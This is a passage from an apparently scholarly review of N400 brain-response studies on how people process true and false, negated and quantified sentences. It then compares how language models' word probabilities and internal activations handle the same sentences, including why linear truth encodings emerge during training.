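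Martin and colleagues raise a further doubt about their N400 result. People do at least buy croissants in shops, so "croissants" is closer in meaning to the rest of the sentence than "brains" is. The N400 might then reflect how far a word's meaning departs from what the context suggests. If so, false words would produce an N400 between those for true and anomalous words, even without a separate process that checks facts.

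### How expected the words were

A more basic weakness of the contrast between "yellow" and "white" is that people who know Dutch trains are yellow also expect to read "yellow". The true word is also the more likely one, as in the affirmative Paris sentences, so the contrast doesn't show how much of the effect comes from truth.

Hald and colleagues reported cloze probabilities for the train sentences in their 2006 study, and Martin and colleagues cite them for the 2004 experiment. Sixteen people completed the sentence fragments. The true words had an average cloze probability of 49%, ranging from 0 to 100%, and the anomalous words had 0%. Hald and colleagues gave no value for the false words because their study did not use them.

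The 2007 study reported that true words had an average cloze probability of 51% and that nobody supplied the false ones. The researchers had replaced any sentence that someone completed incorrectly, and any for which fewer than 12% of people supplied the true word. They did this to make sure that readers knew the facts, because someone who doesn't know what Venice looks like can't notice a mistake about it. But these criteria also guaranteed that every true word was more predictable than its false counterpart.

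Martin and colleagues reduced this difference but did not remove it. After they sorted the sentences by what each reader believed, the average cloze probability was 8.0% for true words and 0.7% for false ones. On a logarithmic scale, this gap is about as large as the gap between 8% and 95%. If the N400 follows the logarithm of probability, as some evidence suggests, predictability could still explain much of the N400 difference between true and false words.

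The fMRI result has the same limitation, because the experiment used the same sentences. The left inferior frontal cortex may respond to anything that makes a word hard to fit into its context.

### Stories that change the expected word

Researchers can separate the facts from the reader's expectations by telling a story that makes a false or absurd description seem natural. If the N400 depends on a statement's real-world truth, the story should not affect it.

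*When Peanuts Fall in Love* (Nieuwland and Van Berkum, 2006) reports two experiments with spoken Dutch stories. In the first, 24 people heard about a psychotherapist whose client was either a sailor or a yacht. The yacht had emotional problems, burst into tears and received the therapist's advice. In the opening sentence, "yacht" produced a larger N400 than "sailor" (F = 5.82). The difference had disappeared by the third sentence (F = 0.19) and was still absent in the fifth (F = 0.95).

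The listeners had not fully accepted the yacht as a client by the third sentence, though. The verb "consoled", just before the yacht was mentioned, still produced a somewhat larger N400 in the yacht story, as if they already expected an odd object. That effect was gone by the fifth sentence.

The first experiment's result might be due to repetition, since the listeners had heard "yacht" several times, or to their no longer paying attention to such silly stories. The second experiment used words that had not come up before. Forty-two people heard stories, including one about a peanut who sings about a girl he has just met. Near the end, the peanut was either "salted" or "in love". "Salted" produced the larger N400 (F = 27.14), even though it is an ordinary property of peanuts. Fit with the story outweighed both the facts about peanuts and the basic distinction between living and lifeless things.

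This is strong evidence that the N400 does not simply register conflict with the real world. It is weaker evidence about what the N400 responds to instead, because "the peanut was in love" is both true within the story and easy to anticipate. Nieuwland and Van Berkum matched the two descriptions for length and frequency, but did not report cloze probabilities. *Can Peanuts Fall in Love with Distributional Semantics?* (2023) describes listeners as more likely to expect "in love", but it infers this from the N400 itself. Word association may also have reduced the N400 to "in love", because the peanut had already been described as "totally crazy about her".

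The 2007 experiment by Hald and colleagues dealt with both problems. Its stories did not contain the critical words or closely related words, and a separate group completed the sentences after reading each story. For example, the 16 participants in the EEG analysis heard either about tourists and gondolas or about a city council that had replaced traffic lights with other road layouts to help its cyclists. They then read that Venice has very many "canals" or "roundabouts". The table gives average voltages over the back of the head, where a lower value means a larger N400. The cloze probabilities include completions similar in meaning to the critical word.

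| Story | Critical word | Cloze probability | Voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gondolas | canals | 85% | 3.01 microvolts |
| Gondolas | roundabouts | 1% | 0.12 microvolts |
| Cyclists | canals | 28% | 2.18 microvolts |
| Cyclists | roundabouts | 58% | 1.76 microvolts |

After the gondola story, the false word produced an N400 2.89 microvolts larger than the true word did. The cyclist story reduced the N400 to "roundabouts" and increased the N400 to "canals", so the two no longer differed reliably (p = 0.416).

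These changes mostly follow the cloze probabilities, except in the last two rows. After the cyclist story, "roundabouts" was the more expected word and should have produced the smaller N400. Based on the 334-reader study, an advantage of 30 percentage points should have made its N400 about 0.7 microvolts smaller, but it was 0.4 microvolts larger. Hald and colleagues interpret this mismatch as a sign that stored world knowledge still has some influence when a story leads readers to expect something else.

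That is possible, and it is this experiment's only hint of something beyond predictability. But the estimate comes from 16 people, and the difference between the two words was not reliable. The association between "Venice" and "canals" could also have made "canals" easier to process, regardless of the story.

Context also affects milder conflicts with what people know. *When Elephants Fly* (2009) describes a study in which readers slowed down at "herself" after "The electrician taught", because most electricians are men. The delay disappeared when readers had learned from an earlier sentence that the electrician was a woman.

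### Counterfactual sentences

A counterfactual describes what would have happened if the past had been different, so it can change which word is true within a single sentence. For *If the real world were irrelevant, so to speak*, Nieuwland and Martin (2012) wrote 120 sets of Spanish sentences using this effect. In the real-world version of one set, America was the first country on the moon because NASA had developed its Apollo Project. In the counterfactual version, NASA had not developed the project, and the first country would have been Russia. Swapping "America" and "Russia" made both sentences false.

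Before the EEG experiment, other students rated the truth of the sentences from 1 to 7 and completed the fragments. The two kinds of sentence were closely matched:

| | True ending: truth rating | True ending: cloze probability | False ending: truth rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world sentences | 5.50 | 65% | 1.55 |
| Counterfactual sentences | 5.62 | 68% | 1.68 |

The analysis covered 27 readers. Voltage was about 1.8 microvolts more negative for false words than for true ones between 300 and 400 milliseconds, and about 1.7 microvolts more negative in the next 100. This difference was the same size in real-world and counterfactual sentences (F below 1 for the change between them), although the words that were true in one were false in the other. "America" produced the smaller N400 when the sentence described history and the larger one when it imagined a different past.

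Word association does not easily explain the result. The counterfactual sentences also contained "NASA", "Apollo" and "moon", which are all associated with "America", yet "America" was the harder word to process in them. The result also counts against the idea that readers first check each word against stored facts and apply the supposition later.

An earlier experiment had suggested such a delay. Ferguson, Sanford and Leuthold (2008), as described by Nieuwland and Martin, asked people to imagine that cats were not carnivores, but a sentence about families feeding their cat carrots still produced a larger N400, as it would without the supposition. Nieuwland and Martin think the context was too weak. If cats did not eat meat, their owners might feed them carrots, but could just as easily feed them something else. Ratings from Ferguson's team support this explanation. People rated the counterfactual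 endings 3.6 out of 5 for plausibility and the corresponding real-world endings 4.6.

Expectation can explain the results of both experiments. "Russia" follows from its supposition and readers can predict it, whereas "carrots" is only compatible with its supposition. Nieuwland and Martin describe their result as a rapid effect of truth, given a sufficiently constraining context, and they suspect that the effect does not require such predictable words. They could not test this with their materials, because they excluded sets in which the true word had a low cloze probability. Separating truth from expectation would require endings matched on cloze probability.

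## Matching cloze probability to isolate truth in brain studies

Quantifiers, such as "most", "all", "few" and "no", state how much of a group a claim covers. Replacing "most" with "few" can make a true sentence false without changing any other word, much as adding "not" can. *Incremental comprehension of spoken quantifier sentences* (Freunberger and Nieuwland, 2016) describes an early experiment by Kounios and Holcomb with sentences such as "All rubies are gems" and "No rubies are spruces". The quantifier did not affect the N400 on the last word, although participants judged the finished sentences correctly.

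In 2010, Urbach and Kutas found that the N400 only partly matched people's plausibility ratings. They used sentences such as "Almost all groupies follow singers", and varied them by replacing "almost all" with "almost no" and "singers" with "boys". People rated "boys" less plausible than "singers" after "almost all", but more plausible after "almost no". "Singers" produced a larger N400 after "almost no" than after "almost all", in line with the ratings, but "boys" produced the same N400 after both.

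Urbach and Kutas concluded that readers apply a negative quantifier only partially while reading, but their results could also reflect how predictable the words were. After "Almost no groupies follow", "boys" is a reasonable ending but hard to predict, because there are so many things that groupies don't follow. Freunberger and Nieuwland make the same point about "Almost no lifeguards protect", which could continue with "cigarettes" or almost anything else. On this view, "almost no" made "singers" less expected without making any other word more expected, which is consistent with the N400s.

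### Building a matched set of sentences

To compare quantifiers fairly, researchers need positive and negative sentences whose endings are equally predictable. They measure cloze probabilities beforehand by asking people who will not take part in the EEG experiment to complete sentence fragments. For the 334-reader experiment in *Dissociable effects of prediction and integration during language comprehension* (Nieuwland, Barr and colleagues, 2020), 30 people completed each version of the fragments with whatever came to mind first, and nobody saw two versions of the same sentence.

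The researchers then choose items so that the conditions have similar cloze probabilities. *The non-stop road from concrete to abstract*, a typical example, compared sentences ending in concrete nouns such as "zoo" with sentences ending in abstract nouns such as "deadline". Thirty-two people supplied the missing nouns. Every sentence had a cloze probability of at least 80%, and the difference between the two conditions was not significant (p = 0.26).

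Nieuwland, Barr and colleagues call this use of significance tests ineffective and unnecessary. A test can miss a real difference if there are few sentences. Suppose two groups of 25 sentences each have cloze values with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The difference between the groups would have to be about 14 points to be significant, so a gap of 10 points would pass as a match. The cloze values are also imprecise. With 30 respondents, a word whose real cloze probability is 50% will score below 41% or above 59% about a third of the time.

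Researchers can compare the quantifiers "most" and "few" if the true endings of both kinds of sentence are equally predictable. But to isolate truth, they need an equally predictable false ending for each true one, which is much harder to find. Researchers who study truth probes rarely attempt either kind of matching.

### Planting flowers in spring or winter

*Quantification, prediction, and the online impact of sentence truth-value* (Nieuwland, 2016) matched positive and negative sentences on cloze probability and truth value. One of its 124 sets of four sentences was "Most/Few gardeners plant their flowers during the spring/winter for best results". "Spring" makes the "most" sentence true and the "few" sentence false, and "winter" does the opposite, so differences between the two words cancel out. Some participants judged whether each sentence was true, while others only read the sentences.

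True endings produced a smaller N400 than false ones in the positive sentences but not in the negative sentences, even though both sets had the same average cloze probability. This pattern held whether or not participants had to verify the sentences.

Nieuwland then fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for differences between people and between sentences, and found that the result depended on cloze probability. At low cloze values, truth had different effects after positive and negative quantifiers, in a pattern resembling Kounios and Holcomb's. The effects became more similar as cloze values rose. Nieuwland concludes that "few" affects the N400 quickly only when readers have already used it to form a strong enough prediction of the next word.

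A little arithmetic shows how such results could arise without any contribution from truth. Suppose that the true ending is more predictable than the false one, and that this reduces its N400 by *e* microvolts. Suppose also that "spring" is more strongly associated with gardeners and flowers than "winter" is, which reduces the N400 to "spring" by *m* microvolts whatever the quantifier. The advantage of the true ending is then

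after "most": e + m

after "few": e − m

If *e* is small, true endings have an advantage after "most" and a disadvantage after "few", which is Fischler's pattern. If *e* is large, they have an advantage after both. In the formula, the gap between the quantifiers is always 2*m*, but Nieuwland found that it narrowed as cloze rose. To account for this, association would have to matter less when readers have a strong prediction.

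The negative sentences with low cloze values are the most informative. They were as true as the others, but their truth did not reduce the N400. At high cloze values, the true word is also the expected one, so predictability alone could explain the truth effects found there.

Association was a known problem with such materials. Nieuwland (2015) had already matched critical words on semantic relatedness to the rest of the sentence, as well as on predictability and rated truth, in *The Truth Before and After*. That experiment used sentences of the form "Before/After the global economic crisis, securing a mortgage was easy/harder".

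Pictures can remove the influence of both association and world knowledge. *Most (but not all) quantifiers are interpreted immediately in visual context* reports an experiment in which participants compared sentences containing "more than half" or "fewer than half" with a picture. The researchers also controlled for predictability across the sentence. Truth affected the N400 immediately after "more than half" but not after "fewer than half". If only expectation and association mattered, both quantifiers should have given the same result. This suggests that negative quantifiers can take longer to process for some other reason.

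However, a picture may create its own associations. In the pilot study *Quantified Sentences as a Window into Prediction and Priming*, De Santo, Rawski and colleagues played eight participants sentences such as "None of the squares are blues" while showing them coloured shapes. The N400 was larger for colours missing from the picture, whether they made the sentence true (after "none") or false (after "all"). Expectation could also explain this, because if all the squares are blue, only "blues" correctly completes "All of the squares are", whereas any other colour correctly completes "None of the squares are".

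### The same sentences spoken aloud

Freunberger and Nieuwland presented the 124 sets as speech, at about two words per second, because they thought intonation might help listeners predict upcoming words. The analysis covered 27 of the 30 participants. After each sentence, listeners rated their agreement with it from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept only trials in which the rating matched the intended truth value.

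| Sentence | True ending | False ending | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive ("practically all postmen...") | −0.47 microvolts | −0.99 microvolts | 0.52 microvolts |
| Negative ("practically no postmen...") | 0.01 microvolts | −0.96 microvolts | 0.97 microvolts |

The N400 was measured as the average voltage between 250 and 450 milliseconds after the critical word began. False endings produced a larger N400 (t = 2.14, where 2.00 counted as significant), and the quantifier did not reliably change this effect. More predictable sentences produced smaller N400s (t = 2.83). Unlike in the reading experiment, cloze probability's influence on the truth effect did not differ reliably between quantifiers (p = 0.3).

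Freunberger and Nieuwland conclude that people can use quantifiers faster when they listen than when they read one word at a time. They may be right, but a significant interaction in one experiment and a non-significant one in another do not show that the experiments differ. The truth effect was also barely significant. The researchers recorded only true sentences and made the false ones by swapping the beginnings of the recordings, so every false sentence contained a splice. They report that the splice was inaudible, and it came long before the critical word, but intonation suited to "practically all" may have sounded slightly odd after "practically no".

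The results also do not show that truth reduced the N400 independently of predictability. The regression used the cloze values of the true endings, so it did not account for how unexpected the false endings were. If cloze had the same effect here as in the 334-reader experiment (2.22 microvolts between 0 and 100%), a cloze advantage for true endings of 23 percentage points in the positive sentences and 44 points in the negative sentences would explain the whole effect of truth. This comparison is rough because one experiment used speech and the other used text.

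The truth effect was no larger in sentences with highly predictable true endings, although it should have been if predictability caused the effect. Freunberger and Nieuwland suggest that the listeners predicted more strongly than the cloze values imply. Another possibility is that the N400 follows the logarithm of probability. On that scale, the step from 0.1% to 10% is more than twice as large as the step from 10% to 80%. If the false word has a real probability of 0.1%, most of the truth effect would therefore already be present in sentences where the true word has a modest cloze value. A separate contribution from truth would produce the same result, and data from 27 listeners cannot distinguish these explanations.

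### Predictability and plausibility in 334 readers

Nieuwland, Barr and colleagues estimated the effects of predictability and plausibility together instead of matching conditions. They reanalysed the 334-reader experiment, whose sentences included "You never forget how to ride a bicycle" and a version with "an elephant". For each version, 31 people rated how plausible the described event was on a scale from 1 to 7. Versions with the more predictable noun averaged 5.9, and those with the less predictable noun averaged 3.8.

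Predictability and plausibility correlated at 0.73. This roughly doubles the variance of each estimate, by the regression formula given earlier, which is tolerable with so many readers. The researchers fitted a separate regression for every 4 milliseconds of the recording at each of 22 electrodes. Each regression also included the noun's frequency and its semantic similarity to the context, calculated from how words occur together in large collections of text.

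| | Predictability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| First clear effect | about 200 milliseconds | about 350 milliseconds |
| Time course | peak at about 330 milliseconds | less peaked, lasting until about 650 milliseconds |
| Location | widespread | strongest on the right |
| Relative size in the N400 window | larger | smaller |

Nouns produced a smaller N400 when they were more predictable and when they were more plausible. Predictability mainly affected the rising part of the wave, and plausibility the falling part. Semantic similarity had no reliable effect once the statistical model included the other two. Leaving out plausibility and similarity made the effect of predictability look stronger, so the usual relation between cloze probability and the N400 probably partly reflects plausibility.

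Nieuwland and colleagues interpret the results to mean that readers first activate a word's meaning, more easily if they have predicted it, and then combine it with the context. They caution that cloze probability may partly reflect the second step and plausibility ratings the first. They had not planned this analysis before collecting the data. When they allowed the effect of plausibility to vary with predictability, it became much smaller but was still significant just after the peak of the predictability effect.

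This is the best evidence that something related to truth affects the N400 when predictability is held constant. Nieuwland and colleagues cite two smaller experiments in which plausible words also produced a smaller N400 than anomalous words that were equally unpredictable. In a third, by Chwilla, Kolk and Vissers, plausibility had an effect even though the words were also equally dissimilar to the context. But an implausible sentence can still be true. Riding an elephant, for example, is unusual but possible. None of these experiments compared true and false endings of equal cloze probability. If the truth of factual statements has a similar effect, it is probably smaller than that of predictability and begins later.

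### Later responses and the task

Signals after the N400 seem more closely tied to judging truth. In *Validating the truth of propositions*, the late negativity appeared only when participants were judging truth. The researchers therefore call truth validation "conditionally automatic", meaning that it happens without special effort, but only if the task has put people in an evaluative mindset.

Other studies have found a voltage difference in the opposite direction. False statements often produce a P600, a positive deflection that begins roughly 600 milliseconds after the critical word. *Yes, You Can?* reports that false statements of general knowledge produced a larger N400, then a P600 between 600 and 900 milliseconds. De Santo and colleagues found a similar positivity after false sentences with "some" and "most", which lasted about 100 milliseconds longer for "most". In *Marking the counterfactual*,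 words that made German counterfactual sentences false produced a larger N400 and a P600. Participants had to rate how acceptable the sentences were, and the researchers note that such tasks make a P600 more likely.

In Freunberger and Nieuwland's listeners, true endings were 1.23 microvolts more positive than false ones in negated sentences between 500 and 800 milliseconds, but 0.49 microvolts more negative in affirmative sentences. The researchers suspect that this late positivity came from the agreement task, since asking participants to verify sentences had also made the voltage more positive in Nieuwland's two reading experiments. They have no good explanation for why it was so strong in true negated sentences. False sentences were sometimes more negative and sometimes more positive than true ones, so none of these late responses can serve as a general marker of truth.

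The task can also affect earlier responses. Freunberger and Nieuwland describe a study by Urbach, DeLong and Kutas (2015) that put a supporting sentence before the quantifier, such as "Alex was an unusual toddler" before a claim about what few or most children prefer. With this context, the N400 matched people's plausibility judgments, but only if participants did not have to make such judgments during the experiment. It is odd that a task about meaning would make the N400 less sensitive to meaning, and Freunberger and Nieuwland point out that the 2015 paper does not explain why.

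*Computational complexity explains neural differences in quantifier verification* (2022) compared brain responses when participants had to verify sentences and when they did not. Checking whether "most" applies requires comparing two quantities, which is more complex than checking "all" or "three". The brain responses specific to quantifiers like "most" disappeared when participants did not have to verify the sentences, so they seem to come from verification rather than ordinary comprehension.

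Truth can affect responses even when participants aren't asked to judge it. Rück and colleagues describe an experiment by Kaup and colleagues in which participants only had to indicate whether a sentence had mentioned two pictured objects. The correct answer was always yes, but participants answered faster after false negated sentences than after true ones. So the slower responses to true negated sentences cannot come entirely from deciding whether to answer "true" or "false".

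*The Cost of the Epistemic Step* describes an experiment by Spychalska and colleagues in which people read the same sentences but judged their truth differently. Participants saw five pictures that all contained a cat, three of which also contained a ball. "Some pictures contain cats" is then literally true but misleading, because "some" usually implies "not all". In participants who mostly judged such sentences false, "cats" produced a larger N400 than "balls", followed by a P600. Participants who mostly judged them true showed neither effect.

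The sentences and pictures were the same for both groups, so the difference must come from how people understood "some". That difference could still reflect expectation, at least for the N400. Someone who takes "some" to mean "some but not all" can expect only "balls" after "Some pictures contain", while someone who accepts the literal meaning could expect either word.

### What the N400 follows

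The experiments with negation, world-knowledge violations and matched cloze values all suggest that expectation is the main influence on the N400. Facts such as the colour of Dutch trains affect it because readers use them to anticipate words. When a true sentence has a hard-to-predict ending, as in "A robin is not a vehicle" or Nieuwland's low-cloze negative sentences, its truth does not reliably reduce the N400. So an N400 difference between true and false sentences does not by itself show that the brain has classified them as true or false, even when the difference depends on what the reader knows.

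Expectation does not explain every result. Plausibility has its own effect from about 350 milliseconds, and "fewer than half" delayed the effect of truth in the picture experiment even though the researchers had controlled for predictability. False endings that readers expect as much as true ones would settle what truth itself contributes, but common misconceptions are unlikely to provide them. Many people would complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney", but most of them presumably believe that Sydney is the capital, and readers who know that it is Canberra will expect "Canberra".

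## What language models' word probabilities do with the same sentences

Researchers can also give the sentences from the brain experiments to a language model and check whether the true ending gets a higher likelihood than the false one. In sentences with "not" or "few", it often does not, so likelihood is not a good enough measure of truth.

### Fischler's sentences in BERT

Ettinger ran this test in 2019 on two versions of BERT, an early language model trained to fill in missing words. The versions had 110 million and 340 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Ettinger paired each of Fischler's 18 subject nouns with its own category and a wrong one, as in "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is a tree", and added 16 items from Nieuwland and Kuperberg. The table shows how often the true ending was more probable than the false one.

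| Sentences | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| Fischler's category statements | 100% (both versions) | 0% (both versions) |
| Natural sentences | 62.5% (smaller), 75% (larger) | 87.5% (smaller), 100% (larger) |
| Less natural sentences | 75% (both versions) | 0% (both versions) |

In Fischler's affirmative statements, the correct category was always among BERT's five most probable words. It came first for only seven or eight of the 18 nouns. For the rest, BERT's top word repeated the subject, as in "A daisy is a daisy". Adding "not" changed the predictions little. After "A robin is not a", the larger version's top five words were "robin", "bird", "penguin", "man" and "fly".

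BERT did much better on natural negations such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy", although each percentage for these items comes from only eight comparisons. Ettinger doubts that naturalness itself explains the improvement and suspects that such statements are more common in the training text. If so, the true ending was more probable because people often write it, not because it is true.

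A language model that ranks "bird" above "tree" after "A robin is not a" may not be making a mistake in predicting text, because the fragment has so many possible endings that no single true one is likely.

### Larger models and "few"

Michaelov and Bergen (2022) used quantifiers to test whether the problem disappears in models larger than BERT, and found that it partly got worse. *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Gupta, 2023) describes their experiment and disputes their conclusion.

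Michaelov and Bergen tested models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters on 960 sentences based on Urbach and Kutas's N400 experiment. For example, they counted a model as correct if it gave "mail" a higher probability than "oil" after "Most postmen carry", and a lower one after "Few postmen carry". Larger models did better with "most" but worse with "few". Researchers call such a decline with size inverse scaling.

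Gupta ran the same comparison without any quantifier and got almost identical curves. The original test had therefore mostly measured how strongly a model associates postmen with mail, which increases with model size. The choice of "oil" was also arbitrary, since "few" could make many other words more probable instead.

Gupta instead compared the same word after different quantifiers. Relative to "most", "few" should make "mail" less probable and "oil" more probable. Larger models did better, but even the largest GPT-3 model reached only about 61%, where guessing would give 50%. When Gupta compared each quantifier with no quantifier, larger models did better with "few" and worse with "most".

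The decline with "most" is hard to interpret. "Postmen carry mail" is already a claim about postmen in general, so adding "most" gives little reason to expect "mail" more strongly. The test with "few" has a different weakness. A sentence can continue after "mail", as in "Few postmen carry mail on horseback", so a high probability for "mail" doesn't mean the model is predicting a false statement.

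### When negation makes larger models worse

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of open endings because the model only chooses between two answers. In *Beyond Positive Scaling*, Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) wrote 1,718 negated questions, such as "Pushing on a pedal isn't an example of?", with "speed" as the correct answer and "force" as the wrong one. They tested four families of models on 100 of these questions, chosen from those where larger models did better than smaller ones on the original version, without the negation.

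Accuracy fell with model size in three of the four families when the models had to answer directly. When the prompt contained worked examples and the models wrote out their reasoning first, accuracy rose with size in all four. Other combinations of model and prompt produced a U-shaped curve, in which accuracy fell and then recovered.

Zhang and colleagues explain all three patterns by splitting the task into answering the original question and registering the negation. Let *q* be the share of original questions that a model answers correctly, and *n* the share of cases in which negation makes it switch its answer. If the two are independent, its accuracy on negated questions is

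nq + (1 − n)(1 − q)

A small model with q = 0.6 that ignores negation completely (n = 0) would score 40% on negated questions. A larger model with q = 0.8 that also ignores negation would score only 20%, because it more reliably gives the answer to the original question. A still larger model with q = 0.9 and n = 0.9 would score 82%. In the GPT-3 models, accuracy on the original questions rose steadily with size, while the ability to tell negated questions from original ones stayed low and then rose steeply. With better prompts, the steep rise occurred in smaller models.

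### How current models process "not"

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happens inside a model. The study tested six base models of about 7 billion parameters each, which have learned only to predict text. It used 648 pairs of prompts. In one pair, "frog" should be more probable than "dog" after "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a", and "dog" should be more probable after a version with "not".

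They also measured sensitivity, the share of pairs in which "not" shifts the balance towards the correct negated answer, even if the wrong answer stays more probable. If "frog" is 50 times as probable as "dog" in the affirmative prompt but only twice as probable in the negated one, the model is sensitive to the negation but still wrong. The last column of the table gives the accuracy after the researchers disabled some of the model's later components.

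| Model | Affirmative accuracy | Negated accuracy | Sensitivity | Negated accuracy, later attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

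The high sensitivity shows that the models don't simply ignore "not", even though their accuracy is near 50%, as it would be if they were guessing. Zhou and colleagues trace the errors to competition between two processes. Both depend on attention heads, components that copy information from earlier word positions to the current one.

In the first process, early layers copy information about "not" to the word it negates. By the fourth layer, a simple classifier can detect from the activations at that word whether it is negated. Middle layers then pass a representation of the whole negated phrase to the end of the prompt. This representation raises the score of "solid" for "not gas" and of "America" for "not in Asia". In the second process, later attention heads raise the score of words associated with the concept, such as "frog" after "amphibian", whether or not it is negated.

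To test this explanation, the researchers blocked attention heads in the later layers from reading any position except the first and the current one. Accuracy on negated prompts rose in all six models, and accuracy on affirmative prompts had almost reached its normal level by the layer where this worked best. The reported gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts they report results on. About a third of the answers to negated prompts were still wrong.

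A model could handle "not gas" either by building a representation of the opposite or by suppressing "gas". Zhou and colleagues found signs of both in Llama-3.1. They translated the output of nine middle layers into words and used another language model to identify relevant ones. Words related to the negated phrase were among the most strongly promoted in more than 80% of examples, and words related to the original concept were among the most strongly suppressed in more than 30%. With up to 90 promoted words per example, some matches may be accidental. But the matches peaked at layer 14, close to where disabling attention reduced accuracy the most.

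The accuracy figures partly reflect how the researchers scored the answers, since "dog" is only one of many correct endings. When Zhou and colleagues averaged the scores of several correct and several wrong answers, accuracy on negated prompts improved greatly. Still, the figures show that a model can process "not" correctly in its middle layers and give a false ending the higher likelihood. The strongest systems of 2026 are much larger and have had further training, so how well they handle negation can't be judged from these figures.

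### Surprisal as the counterpart of the N400

BERT's probabilities for Fischler's sentences followed the same pattern as the N400, with and without "not". Surprisal also predicts the N400 well in ordinary sentences. In Michaelov and colleagues' reanalysis of the 334-reader experiment, GPT-3's surprisal improved the fit of a regression that already included cloze values, but cloze values did not improve the fit of one that already included GPT-3's surprisal.

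Surprisal may even account for effects that researchers had attributed to word association. Michaelov and colleagues discuss an experiment with the sentence "Jack studied medicine in a university and works as a doctor/patient/tenant now". Nobody supplied "patient" or "tenant" in the cloze task, and people rated them equally implausible, but "patient" produced a smaller N400. Surprisal from two older language models predicted this difference, so the two words may have differed in predictability.

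Word probabilities seem to predict the N400 but not later brain responses. *Distinct social-linguistic processing between humans and large audio-language models* (2025) reports that surprisal from Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts speech, predicted EEG voltage between 300 and 600 milliseconds after a word, but not between 600 and 1,000 milliseconds, when signals related to judging truth tend to appear.

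A good statistical fit does not show that brains and models predict words in the same way. In *Clozing the Gap*, Nair and Oh (2026) found that GPT-2's surprisal generally predicted reading times better than cloze values did. This advantage disappeared when they estimated GPT-2's probabilities from small samples of words, as many as there were answers in the cloze task, so some of it had come from measuring small probabilities more precisely. Larger models also don't always fit human data better. Earlier studies had found that surprisal from larger models predicted reading times less well, and *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) extends this finding to brain imaging. For the N400, by contrast, Michaelov and colleagues found that better language models gave a better fit.

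Surprisal is therefore the nearest thing in a language model to the N400. Neither is a reliable sign of truth, because both depend on how expected a word is. A truth probe instead uses the model's activations, which can contain information missing from the next-word probabilities. But training rewards a model only for predicting text, so it is not obvious why its activations should represent truth.

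### Why truth helps prediction

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* offers the explanation that if true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, then whether one statement is true helps to predict the next. For example, someone who has just written that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat.

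The researchers looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labeled events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the labels record whether an event happened according to the text. An article that correctly reports that something did not happen also counts as containing a false event.

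To study the idea without such complications, the researchers trained small models on artificial examples. Each example had two subjects, each followed by an attribute, as in "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". The attributes were either both correct or both random.

Suppose that half of the examples are true and that there are *N* possible attributes, where *N* is large. A model that ignores the first pair does best by giving the correct second attribute a probability of about one half and spreading the rest evenly over all attributes. Its surprisal at the second attribute is then about 1 bit in true examples and 1 + log₂ *N* bits in false ones. A model that detects whether the first pair was true can give the correct attribute a probability of 1 in true examples and treat all attributes as equally probable in false ones. Its surprisal is then 0 bits in true examples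 and log₂ *N* bits in false ones, about 1 bit lower in each case.

If a share ρ of the examples is true, the average saving is

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is largest at ρ = 0.5. It falls to 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99 and to zero if every example is true.

### How a single layer can do it

The simplest version of the model has one layer, in which attention averages information from the items so far. After training, each item in the first pair contributes to the activations in a characteristic way:

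- "France" adds "Paris", the attribute it predicts, and subtracts itself.
- "Paris" adds "France", the subject it belongs to, and subtracts itself.
- "Rome" adds "Italy" and subtracts itself.

These contributions cancel in "France, Paris", but none cancel in "France, Rome", which leaves four terms: plus "Paris", minus "France", plus "Italy" and minus "Rome". The activation vector therefore has a larger norm for a false statement than for a true one.

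A linear probe cannot use this difference in length directly. Because the contributions add up, the vectors for "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome" have the same sum as those for "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris". Any linear score therefore gives the two true statements the same total as the two false ones, so it cannot rank both true statements above both false ones.

Layer normalisation, a standard step in language models, removes this obstacle. In the simplified model, it divides each vector by its length, so every component of a longer vector shrinks more, including those that all statements share. If all the weights in the example are 1, a shared component that starts at 1 ends up at 0.71 in a true statement and 0.58 in a false one. A linear probe can then separate the statements by putting a threshold between these values.

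The rescaling also lowers the model's prediction loss, the average surprisal that training is designed to reduce. It does so because larger gaps between scores concentrate the probability on fewer words when the model converts scores into probabilities. After a true first pair, the correct second attribute clearly has the highest score and gets a high probability. After a false first pair, it only ties with the first subject's correct attribute, so the probability is spread more evenly.

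When the researchers trained all parts of a one-layer model, with 99% of the examples true, the model learned in two phases. Within the first 1,000 batches of examples, it memorised the facts and gave the correct second attribute a probability of nearly 1, even when the first pair was false. A linear probe could separate true from false examples only after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the probability of the correct attribute began to fall in false examples, as it should. With 99.9% true examples, the truth encoding appeared later. With only true examples, it did not appear in the fully trained model, because it would not have improved the model's predictions.

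### From the small model to large ones

The two phases also appeared when the researchers trained models with up to nine layers on simple English facts, paired so that both were true or both false. They then looked for similar behaviour in models trained on ordinary text. In Llama-3-8B, the correct answer to a factual question was about 4.6 times less probable after two false sentences than after true ones. A linear classifier separated true from false statements with more than 95% accuracy in the middle and later layers. Adding the difference-of-means direction to the activations tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences, so the truth direction affected the model's predictions, as it must if the hypothesis is correct.

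The development was more gradual in Pythia-6.9B, a model whose developers published versions from different stages of training. The table shows how often the model completed a fact correctly and how well a probe could detect whether the surrounding statements were true.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
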